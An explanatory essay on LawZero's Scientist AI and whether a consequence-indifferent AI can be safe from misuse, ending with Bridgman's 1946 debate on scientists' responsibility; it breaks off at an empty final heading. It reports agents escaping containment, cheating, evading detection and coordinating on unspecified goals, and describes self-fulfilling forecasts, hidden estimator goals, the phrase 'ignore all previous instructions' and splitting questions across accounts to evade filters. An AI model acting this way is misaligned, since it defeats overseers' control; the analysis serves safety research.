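# Whether an AI that is indifferent to consequences can be safe when other people use its results

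## How an AI without aims can still contribute to harm

Much of the research on AI safety concerns systems that might pursue goals their makers never intended. One proposed remedy is to build a system with no goals, which would answer questions about the world as accurately as possible. An *indifferent solver* is a system that produces correct answers and has no preference about what happens once people use them.

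*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, describes an AI researcher with no stake in its answers, which the research organisation is building. The paper takes the laws of physics as its model, since gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is under the tree. It proposes to achieve this indifference through "consequence invariance", which means that the system never receives feedback about the effects of its answers during training. Training therefore cannot teach it to prefer answers with particular effects. The system may still accurately predict that an answer will lead to someone's death, but it has no preference that would make this a reason not to answer.

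The system's designers, Fornasiere and colleagues, write that it "could still be misused" and that access to it will need to be restricted and regulated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the same design, also warns that a user could exploit the system's ability to form theories and draw inferences to cause harm.

### Three sources of harm

Harm from an AI system can come from its own aims, its errors, or what people do with its correct answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies harms in nearly the same way, by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

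Misalignment means that an AI acts on aims its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers pass human checks even though it knows they are wrong. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI or a finding to do harm, such as a hacker who gets an AI's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Mistakes can cause harm without an adversary. For example, an AI that runs a power grid may overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. They warn that these categories overlap, since a misaligned system might, for instance, recruit a malicious person to help it.

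An indifferent solver has no aims that could go wrong and, by definition, makes no errors. A real system would not fully meet either condition. If both hold, the only source of harm left to examine is other people's use of correct answers.

The boundary between misalignment and misuse depends on whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users or society as a whole. On the widest reading, an AI that did exactly what a poisoner asked would be misaligned with society. Under the narrower definition, that is misuse, a separate problem with different remedies.

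Reducing the risk of misalignment may even increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that anyone who plans to do harm with an AI needs one that reliably does what its operator wants, which a well-aligned system does and a badly misaligned one does not. The paper concludes that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though in principle alignment need not do so. Its argument concerns future AI agents that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work and pursue goals, so it applies only partly to a solver that pursues none. A solver that only answers leaves the user to carry out the plan, but the point about reliability still applies because a malicious user also needs the answers to be right.

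Making an AI more accurate does not stop people from using its answers to cause harm. Withholding those answers also keeps them from people who would use them well, because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A tide table, for example, is useful to both fishermen and smugglers. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty in computer security, where attack tools rely on the methods that defenders need for finding weaknesses.

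### What an answer adds

A correct answer contributes to harm only so far as it lets someone do what they could not otherwise have done, or do it better. Researchers call this contribution uplift: how much more a person can do with a tool or finding than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a change in human capability attributable to AI access, which is good or bad depending on who benefits and to what end. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) turns harmful uplift into a ratio, a person's performance with the AI divided by the same person's performance alone:

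U = (performance with AI) / (performance alone)

If a home cook's soufflé rises two times in ten without help and six times in ten with an AI's advice, the AI's uplift is the ratio of those rates, which is 3. A cook who goes from one success in a hundred to three has the same uplift but still fails 97 times in a hundred, so the ratio means little without the two rates. The ratio has no finite value for someone who could not have succeeded alone. It also depends on what the cook has to work with before the AI is added. Bengio and colleagues describe uplift studies as comparisons with a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI. A cook who already had a search engine and recipe books would gain less from the AI than one who had neither.

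Written answers also leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, such as how to ride a bicycle. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think novices who want to make biological or chemical weapons still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. They also report that AI systems can now supply some tacit knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting is a large part of laboratory skill, but the work also takes manual skill, and the study does not show that a novice could make such a weapon.

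### Five stages from question to use

Several decisions separate a question from a harmful act, and different people make them. Suppose an engineer chooses to study whether a strong magnet will open a common type of door lock. The engineer buys a few locks and tests them. If one opens, the engineer must decide whether to release the result to everyone, only to the manufacturer, or to nobody. A thief who hears of it would still have to get a suitable magnet and learn how to place it before using it on somebody's door.

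With an AI in the engineer's place, the stages stay the same and many of the deciders change.

| Stage | Who decides when the researcher is a person | Who decides when an AI answers the public |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The researcher, often with an employer or funder | The user; the developer can train the system to refuse certain kinds of question |
| Doing the work | The researcher and colleagues, who can stop at any point | The developer, if it monitors the system and interrupts it |
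| Releasing the result | The researcher, co-authors, an employer, a journal's editors | The developer, through filters and limits on access; after that, the user |
| Acquiring the means | The would-be user, suppliers, regulators | The same people, though the user can also ask the AI for advice |
| Using it | The person who holds the means | The person who holds the means |

An engineer may take weeks to get from an idea to its announcement, and a colleague or manager can object at any point. An AI system can choose a problem, work on it and release the result in a single exchange, because answering the user releases the result to that user. The system's developer seldom looks at individual questions, but sets rules in advance for whole classes of them and uses software to apply those rules.

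Shah and colleagues set out what a developer can do at these stages. It can train the model to decline harmful requests, monitor use, and reserve the most dangerous abilities for vetted users. Monitoring can involve programs that score how likely an exchange is to be harmful, readings of the model's internal activity, or staff who audit the text by hand. Developers already block many people from using their models. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That figure includes bans for breaching its commercial terms and its rules on supported regions, so it is not a count of malicious users.

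A developer gives up most of this control when it publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can run such a model offline, where no one can oversee its use, and that users can remove its safeguards. The user then decides alone at each of the first three stages, and the only outside checks left are on materials, equipment and the act itself.

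### Ten million questions

Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how much depends on scale. Suppose people put 10 million questions to an indifferent solver, and it answers every one correctly. Ten of the questions are dangerous and come from people who mean harm. One such answer in ten leads to harm, while the other nine come to nothing because the asker loses interest, runs out of money or gets caught. The expected number of harmful uses is

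10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1

The first factor is the number of questions, the second is the share that are dangerous and asked with malicious intent, and the third is the chance that answering one of these leads to harm. The solver's aims are not a factor. If a system full of goodwill towards humanity gave the same ten answers, the total would still be one. Goodwill could lower the total only by changing what the system does, for instance by leading it to refuse, and an indifferent solver refuses only if its developers build that in.

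An expected value of one is an average, so the actual number of harmful uses could be zero or three. If the ten cases are independent, the chance of at least one harmful use is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the number of questions grows a hundredfold, to a billion, and the other two factors stay the same, a thousand questions are both dangerous and asked with malicious intent. The expected number of harmful uses is then 100, and the chance of none is practically zero.

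Someone would have to prevent 99 of every 100 harmful uses to bring the expected number back to one. Suppose the developers use a filter that catches 99% of malicious questions and wrongly blocks one harmless question in a thousand (both figures are again invented). Out of a billion questions, the filter stops 990 malicious ones and about a million harmless ones, so it refuses roughly a thousand people with ordinary purposes for each person who meant harm. Making the filter stricter would worsen that ratio, and loosening it would let more harm through.

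Real systems already work at this scale. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or 10 million in less than six minutes. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. But most messages to a chatbot are unlike research questions, and the true share of dangerous ones could be far above or below one in a million.

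The sum includes some malicious askers who would otherwise have found their answer in a library. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If 60 of the 100 harmful uses would have happened anyway, the solver's marginal contribution is 40. The sum also counts a burglary and an epidemic as one harmful use each, and it omits the benefits of the harmless answers. The proportions may also change as use grows, because a system known for answering anything might draw more people who want dangerous answers.

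### A scientist's choices

A human scientist who sees where their work is heading can refuse to continue, resign, warn others, or finish the work and keep silent about it. Scientists who do any of these for fear of the consequences are acting on a preference about outcomes, which an indifferent solver lacks. The people around the solver have to supply other safeguards, and these differ from a scientist's own decision to act.

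Developers can train a model to refuse requests, though Shah and colleagues point out that the training must also withstand jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. A chemist who receives an odd request from a stranger can ask what it is for and call the stranger's employer, but an AI system often has only the text of the request, which could be the same whether the user is honest or lying.

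When a scientist resigns in protest, the project loses skill that a successor may need years to rebuild. A developer using an AI doesn't face this loss, because it can run many copies of the model at once and none of them resigns. Warning others requires someone who is troubled by what they know. Bengio and colleagues define whistleblowing as the disclosure, by a member of an organisation, of illegal or unethical activities within it. When an AI does the work, that member has to be a person who happens to see the exchange, such as an employee who reviews flagged conversations. A scientist can also keep a result secret. This safeguard is even harder to replace, because a system built to answer questions gives the result to whoever asked, and its developer may never learn that the result exists.

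These options have limits for human scientists too. A scientist can misjudge where the work leads, or resign only for a rival to publish the same finding a month later. Some scientists also care no more about applications than the solver does.

A person also works at only one person's speed. Shah and colleagues observe that merely automating current human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. Slow work is also a safeguard, because when a scientist spends a year on a problem, colleagues, editors and officials have a year to notice. On the other hand, a profession changes its habits one person at a time, whereas a developer can rewrite a rule for every user of its service overnight. Any gap in the new rule is then also open to every user.

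## Scientist AI: a design for a researcher with no stake in its answers

Before any powerful AI existed, researchers were proposing to let one act on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this kind of system, which they called an oracle AI. They assumed that an oracle might have goals of its own, so much of the paper concerns ways to contain or control it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate people through its answers.

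In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route; the driver then decides whether to take it. An agent, in his terms, would also carry out the plan it calculated.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took up the idea in a blog post of May 2023, *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?* He proposed systems that build theories and answer questions but never act on their own. People could then have many of the benefits of AI without first working out how to give a machine the right goals. Bengio conceded that this left a political problem, which was how to get companies and countries to keep to such systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper of February 2025, named the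 design Scientist AI and divided it into a part that proposes theories to explain the data and a part that uses them to answer questions. Bengio founded LawZero that June to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

LawZero's 2026 papers differ from older work on oracles, in which Armstrong and his co-authors wanted to contain a finished superintelligence. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. AI agents have already shown the behaviour these researchers hope to avoid. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents from mid-2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody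 had specified.

Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a mixture of intelligence, goals and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. A chess engine has the goal of winning, but it can only move pieces on a board. LawZero wants a system with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and no goals, because it reasons that a system without goals has no reason to use its abilities in any particular direction.

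### Telling facts from claims

The language models behind today's chatbots first learn by predicting the next word in a vast body of text. People wrote that text to persuade, amuse or deceive one another, so a model that learns to continue it learns how people pursue their aims. It also learns to repeat common claims, whether or not they are true.

LawZero's first step is to rewrite the training text so that it attributes claims to their sources. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it, and Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a system can safely learn the attributed version as a fact. The rewriting, which they call contextualisation, presents direct measurements, proven theorems and the output of computer programs as plain statements. It presents everything else as an event in which a particular source said something at a particular time and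 place. If the internet filled up with pages declaring the Earth flat, a conventional model would drift towards agreeing with them, while a system trained on attributed text would learn more about the people who write such pages.

The system still has to work out whether a claim is true, which it does by treating the claim's truth as an unknown and estimating it from all the evidence. For every assertion in the data, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider the assertion's truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. They expect the system to favor facts over other explanations as the data accumulate, because a single fact can explain many assertions by people who have never met.

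They present this as an assumption that needs testing, and it will be hardest to satisfy outside mathematics and the sciences. Most writing about politics or history consists of claims, so the system would have few direct measurements from which to learn what it means for such a claim to be true. The paper also specifies what the rewriting must achieve but gives no finished procedure for it.

### The estimator and the generator

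Scientist AI has two main components. The estimator takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the estimator might return 0.05. In slightly simplified notation, the training target that Bengio and colleagues set for this component, which they call the Predictor, is

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

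Here y is the statement, x is whatever the question takes as given, and D is the training data. Q is the estimator's answer. P is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad, neutral prior opinion and updating it on all the data. Nobody can compute P exactly for most interesting questions, so the estimator approximates it. Honesty here means that the answer depends on the evidence and never on the consequences of giving it. An honest estimator can still be wrong if its data are poor.

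A researcher needs ideas as well as probabilities. The generator, or Explainer, proposes hypotheses and lines of argument, and the estimator estimates how likely each statement in them is to be true. Given a mathematical conjecture, the generator might sketch several proofs. The estimator would assess their steps, and the final probability would be an average over the sketches. The generator can produce misleading or one-sided arguments without much harm, because the estimator assesses them before they affect the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a court that judges charges brought by the police. Only the estimator has to be neutral, which is easier to achieve than making the whole system neutral.

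Consequence invariance is meant to keep the estimator neutral as it learns. Among other things, developers may not reward it for pleasing users, or save several versions and keep whichever performs best after release, since that could favour a version whose answers had changed the world in a way that helped its performance. They may record what happened after an answer and include it in the data for a later training run, but only as one more observation.

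Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a symmetry between futures that the past gives no reason to tell apart, such as a fair coin landing heads or tails. If two such futures are swapped, training must treat an estimator and its mirror image under the swap in the same way. Training that rewarded the estimator for bringing about heads would break the symmetry, because the mirror image would bring about tails and receive less reward. They concede that the symmetry is hard to verify by watching how a system behaves. It also permits some steering. In their example of a number that drifts up and down a line, it rules out pushing the number towards a point on one side but not towards the centre.

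### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even an estimator that never receives feedback has to forecast a world in which people read its forecasts. Suppose a newspaper prints the estimator's probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank within a month. In this example, with invented figures, most depositors stay calm if the printed probability is below 50%, and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or higher, they panic and the chance is 99%. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because the chance would be 10% after it was printed. Only forecasts of 10% and 99% remain correct once people have read them.

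One of these two accurate forecasts ruins the bank, and a system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to publish that one. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not. For an accurate forecast p, this error averages p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. The system would cut its average error to about a ninth by predicting a run and so causing one.

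LawZero's solution is to ask only counterfactual questions during training. Each question specifies the printed forecast, so the estimator never chooses one. For example, it might be asked how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed 10%, and how likely if it printed 99%. The correct answers are 10% and 99%, and training gives the estimator no incentive to get either forecast printed. Fornasiere and colleagues draw on Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's 2017 description of an oracle that is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

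The newspaper still needs a single figure, and LawZero's papers differ on how to choose it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the forecast that commits least about the future. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the *scaffold*, the ordinary code around the estimator, which must follow explicit, audited criteria and may choose the forecast with less predicted harm. Both rules give 10% in this example, but they could disagree if the two self-consistent forecasts were 2% and 60%. If the forecast that commits least is the one nearest to even odds, the first rule would choose 60%, and printing that would probably bring down the bank. A scaffold that weighed harm would choose 2%, so the people who write the rule are making a decision about the bank.

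The method also depends on correct answers to counterfactual questions, which historical data can seldom settle. If the newspaper prints 10% and no run follows, nobody learns what would have happened if it had printed 99%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts affect their own outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. But panicking depositors may behave quite differently from the participants in such cases, and Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating these counterfactuals accurately an open problem.

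### What the theorem proves

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, describes the paper's central result as a mathematical argument that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The argument concerns estimators that acquire hidden goals and might, for instance, keep understating the risk of actions that would help them escape human control.

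The system's designers first specify a harmful event, such as the loss of human oversight. An estimator counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after safety checks, would raise the odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with releasing no answers at all. The theorem bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous estimator at any given step:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

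The possible estimators are grouped by the size of their training error. R is the largest fraction of dangerous estimators in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous estimator would be at most one in a million.

The result is reassuring only if C and R are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many errors in the same direction. In their example, an estimator checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If one estimator in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of estimators making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also expect C to be small,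 because consequence invariance removes any signal that would guide training towards dangerous estimators.

That number is enormous almost entirely because the example assumes the errors are independent. If a single misconception, such as the belief that anyone who sounds cheerful must be well, caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction could be close to one in a hundred. The theorem does not assume independence, and the example is meant only to give a sense of scale. But there is no measured value to use instead, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice.

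The theorem also assumes that a perfectly honest estimator, behind the same safety checks, would be safe enough over a whole series of answers. It does not cover isolated honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, so it does not address the main danger from an indifferent solver.

The guarantee also does not prevent anyone from using the estimator as part of an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the estimator to predict how likely each is to achieve some goal, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. Although the estimator would still have no goal, the program as a whole would pursue one using all of the estimator's knowledge. LawZero describes agentic extensions as a direction of its current research.

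The case for Scientist AI is so far theoretical, because LawZero's 2026 papers report no experiments on a trained version. Bengio and colleagues propose training many estimators from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. In July LawZero (2026) announced that it will use computing resources donated by the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail, which estimates whether another AI system's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

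### Misuse and the threshold for refusing

Protection against misuse has to come from outside the estimator. Fornasiere and colleagues want access restricted and regulated, but they think a safe public version is feasible and are optimistic that two limits on questions may be enough. Users could ask only in "fact mode", the wording that the training text reserves for known information, and could not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD. A second instance of Scientist AI would estimate how likely each answer was to lead to harm and filter out the dangerous questions.

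The limits on wording let some dangerous questions through, so the design relies heavily on that second instance. In LawZero's example of a refusal, a user enters a factual statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The estimator gives a 55% probability that the statement is true, then a 30% probability that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. A user can thus ask for dangerous knowledge without mentioning an expert, and only the estimate of harm stops the answer.

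The rule is to refuse if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In the version that Bengio and colleagues analyse, the scaffold measures marginal risk by comparing the chance of harm if it releases the answer with the chance if it withholds it. The comparison uses the logarithm of the odds, so it depends on the ratio by which the odds rise. Raising the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million counts the same as raising it from 30% to 46%, although the second change adds about 160,000 times as much risk.

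A refusal can reveal information. If the scaffold released low probabilities for recipes that fail and withheld only the high ones, a user could take a refusal to mean that the recipe works. To prevent this, the scaffold would have to refuse such questions whatever the answer.

LawZero expects familiar jailbreaks to be much less effective, because the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words. A patient user could still split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The estimator keeps no memory between questions. The scaffold may consider earlier questions, but a user could spread them across several accounts. Suppose each answer multiplies the odds of harm by 1.01, too little to trigger a refusal, and the effects compound. After 500 answers, the odds would have risen about 145-fold. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually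 acceptable answers could add up in this way, and leave several possible methods of limiting the total risk to future work.

In the earlier example, ten of 10 million questions were dangerous. If the filter misses 5% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 10,000 harmless questions to catch nine or ten dangerous ones, and has a 60% chance of catching all ten. If one dangerous answer in ten leads to harm, as before, the filter reduces the expected number of harmful uses from 1 to 0.05.

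On these figures, the threshold would also have to be very low. The filter blocks about 10,010 questions, of which 9.5 on average come from people who mean harm, and about one of those would have led to harm. The average probability of harm among the blocked questions is therefore about 1 in 10,500. An accurate estimator would give probabilities of about that size unless it knew more about who was asking. A threshold of 30%, or even 1%, would let through almost every question except those whose wording revealed the asker's intentions.

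To catch most of the dangerous questions, then, the designers would need a threshold of around 1 in 10,000. They would be deciding that preventing one harmful use is worth turning away about 10,000 people with ordinary questions. Most people would probably find that excessive for preventing a burglary, but they might want a far lower threshold for preventing an epidemic.

Bengio and colleagues leave it to the system's designers to define harm and set the threshold. They call the choice of harmful event an important and very difficult normative question, and do not try to resolve it. Fornasiere and colleagues call for regulated access but do not name a regulator. Be Giant describes LawZero's goal as giving control of AI to the people who use and deploy it, rather than to the few companies that build it. A hospital and a school might reasonably want different thresholds, but if every organisation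 chose its own, someone with a dangerous question would only need to find the organisation with the most permissive threshold.

The rule also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that withholding one can itself be risky, for example when a doctor urgently needs to know how a poison works.

With the filter in place, Scientist AI as a whole is no longer indifferent to consequences. Although the estimator has no preference about what happens, the scaffold enforces one its designers chose.

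### Can a scientist leave value judgements to others?

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether one person can estimate the facts while another supplies the values. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended the detached scientist in the 1940s. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

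Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. Scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people combine that probability with their own values. They could not set the right standard of evidence, because people use the same finding for many purposes. A measurement of a glue's strength may be good enough for a toymaker but not for an aircraft manufacturer. Scientist AI's estimator closely resembles Jeffrey's scientist, since it reports a probability and somebody else sets the threshold that determines the decision.

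Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 55% has accepted the hypothesis that 55% is the correct figure, and must have judged the evidence for it to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about that degree of belief.

Jeffrey's answer is more convincing for an ideal reasoner than for a machine that people must build. Its developers must decide when to stop training and how much error to tolerate. They also decide which records to treat as measurements and include in the data as facts, which amounts to accepting those records. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a certain weight to safety-relevant questions, so the designers' view of what matters affects which questions the estimator learns to answer accurately.

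These choices do not give the estimator a stake in its answers, because a probability can be unbiased even if people's values determined how much work went into it. Jeffrey's defence therefore works fairly well for individual estimates, but it does not extend to the whole system, which has to release or withhold each answer. The right standard for that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, as Rudner argued about drugs and belt buckles.

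### Whether useful design requires reasoning about effects

A system can search for a mathematical proof without considering the outside world, because the rules of logic alone determine whether each step is valid. But an engineer designing a bridge has to consider what wind and traffic will do to it, and a chemist designing a drug has to consider what it will do inside a patient. If the most useful research depends on reasoning about effects, a system that is indifferent to them may seem poorly suited to it.

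LawZero replies that a system can predict effects without having preferences about them. Its intended uses, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, include predicting whether a drug will treat a lung disease or whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions. The generator could propose a thousand bridge designs, the estimator could give the probability that each bridge would stand for a century, and an engineer could choose among them based on their own preference for a bridge that stays up.

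This works well when a person makes the choice and the existing data are good enough. But much design work means building something, testing it and trying again, and Scientist AI performs no experiments. If two theories fit past observations equally well, it averages their predictions instead of looking for a test that would decide between them, so somebody else has to choose the experiments. Bengio and colleagues would allow auditable code to search databases and run tools while the estimator stayed unchanged, but they leave the design of full agents to later work. They warn that training the estimator on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressures that consequence invariance is supposed to exclude. They also acknowledge the worry that more active systems would outcompete one with these restrictions.

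Automated searches can also exploit errors. A program that scores a million designs and keeps the top scorers will tend to keep some that the estimator has overrated, since the scores don't distinguish them from good designs. It may also find designs that are dangerous in ways the official definition of harm does not cover. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand such optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. Their argument is reasonable when people ask questions one at a time, but less so if a program can try a million designs against the guardrail and keep whatever passes.

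### The power that knowledge confers

In *ASI Existential Risk: Reconsidering Alignment as a Goal* (2025), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argued that the main danger from superintelligent AI is the power that comes from deep knowledge of the world, whoever holds it. This argument would still apply if LawZero's design worked perfectly. Nielsen thinks the distinction between misalignment and misuse matters less than the dangerous knowledge itself. If a cheap and simple way of killing huge numbers of people exists, a system that understands nature well enough could find it, and somebody might then use it. He also argued that work on alignment can make AI more attractive to customers and so speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

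The argument applies especially to Scientist AI, because LawZero is trying to build a system that understands the causes of everything we observe. The estimator, the component that contains this understanding, cannot refuse a question. In Bengio and colleagues' specification, it always returns a probability, and only the scaffold can withhold an answer. A thief who copied the estimator, or an employee or government with full access to it, could run it without the scaffold and have an indifferent solver that answered every question. With an ordinary language model, they might have to undo some of its training to remove the safeguards.

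A possible reply is that the same knowledge helps defenders. LawZero expects Scientist AI to help medical and cybersecurity researchers and to monitor other AI systems. If companies will build equally knowledgeable agents anyway, an honest system that can check those agents' actions might reduce the overall danger. This reply depends on defenders getting access first or acting faster, and a more accurate estimator does not ensure either.

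How serious Nielsen's danger is depends partly on facts that no AI design can change. If every method of causing a catastrophe requires a large laboratory and rare materials, governments can still control the laboratories and materials after the knowledge has spread. If some methods require only a garage and common supplies, protection depends much more on blocking the answer, and a filter that misses 5% of dangerous questions gives limited protection. If ten in every 10 million questions were dangerous, the filter would let one through for every 20 million questions asked.

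## Bridgman and Fieser: two scientists who disclaimed responsibility

Scientist AI leaves other people to decide what to do with its answers. The physicist Percy Bridgman thought human scientists should be able to do the same. Bridgman, who spent his career at Harvard, won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his research on materials under extreme pressure. That December, sixteen months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he gave a talk to scientists and philosophers in Boston, *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (Bridgman, 1946). He argued that scientists have no special duty to control how society uses their discoveries. The *Scientific Monthly* printed the talk in 1947, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project, reprinted it in March 1948. Later that year, *Time* quoted a blunter version: "If anybody should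 feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

### Bridgman's argument

Bridgman did not deny that physicists had helped to cause the bomb. As the philosopher Mahmoud Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, explains, he distinguished being a cause of something from having a moral obligation to make sure that society uses it well. He rejected only the obligation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

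1. Understanding nature is immensely valuable, and it demands everything a scientist is capable of.
2. Scientists therefore need the freedom to study any subject with any tool.
3. A duty to make sure that other people use discoveries well would take away some of that freedom.
4. Politicians and officials can control applications instead, by deciding which research to fund and which industries to regulate.
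5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore have no duty to control what others do with their discoveries.

Bridgman's case for the third step is partly political. He argued that if scientists had such a duty, society would have a right to demand that they fulfil it and to punish them if they failed, and he thought a free society could have no such right. In his view "society" is only a collection of individuals, and none of them may demand another's labour. This argument doesn't rule out a duty to avoid harming people, because that duty is not a demand for labour. Free societies impose it on drivers and builders without taking over their lives.

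The fourth step matters most for other people's safety. Unlike the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who claimed that his own work was harmless, Bridgman accepted that discoveries could do great damage and thought somebody should prevent it. But he conceded in *Some of the Broader Implications of Science* (1957) that nothing guarantees society will put new inventions to good use.

Bridgman's conduct was less detached than his argument. In his 1939 "Manifesto by a Physicist", he announced that he would no longer show his equipment to citizens of totalitarian states or discuss his experiments with them. Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, objected that a wider campaign of this kind by scientists would fail. During the war, Bridgman asked for more demanding work, and for the bomb project he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under pressure.

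In March 1946, before the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, Bridgman wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the remote possibility that a bomb might make the ocean explode. He worried most that, if the ocean survived, the public would learn that scientists had taken the risk on a weak argument and might suppress scientific freedom in response. The explosion itself troubled him less because it would matter little to "a world of dead men". These priorities are odd, but a scientist with no preference about consequences would have had no reason to write the letter.

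### The replies of 1948

The *Bulletin* printed six comments with Bridgman's paper. They came from the chemist Harold Urey, the physicists I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge, the sociologists Herbert Goldhamer and William Ogburn, and Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the magazine's editors. According to Jalloh, some held that scientists can take consequences into account voluntarily, out of inner compulsion, or because they are citizens like everyone else.

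This reply answers Bridgman's fear of coercion, because nobody would be punished. It also makes safety depend on the scientist's inner compulsion. An indifferent AI has no such compulsion and is not a citizen, so it cannot take on the milder kind of responsibility that Bridgman's critics proposed for him.

The same issue opened with a lecture by J. Robert Oppenheimer, Bridgman's former student, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Oppenheimer (1948), in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, wrote that physicists "have known sin", a phrase that people often set against Bridgman's remark about God. But the two men held similar views on the practical question. Oppenheimer thought that scientists could not predict what their research would do for humanity, except that sound research would produce knowledge. He did not argue against scientists assuming responsibility for the results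 of their work, but he thought that doing so had been ineffective in the past and always would be. He thought their true responsibility was to the integrity of their science, though he added that it would be "a tragic naivete" to think that meeting this responsibility would ensure good uses.

Oppenheimer thus agreed that scientists could not control applications, but he did not share Bridgman's confidence that other people would control them. His point about prediction fits some kinds of research better than others. A physicist studying cosmic rays may have no idea what will come of the work, while a chemist whom the government has asked for a better bomb knows a good deal about how it will be used.

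### Recklessness and negligence

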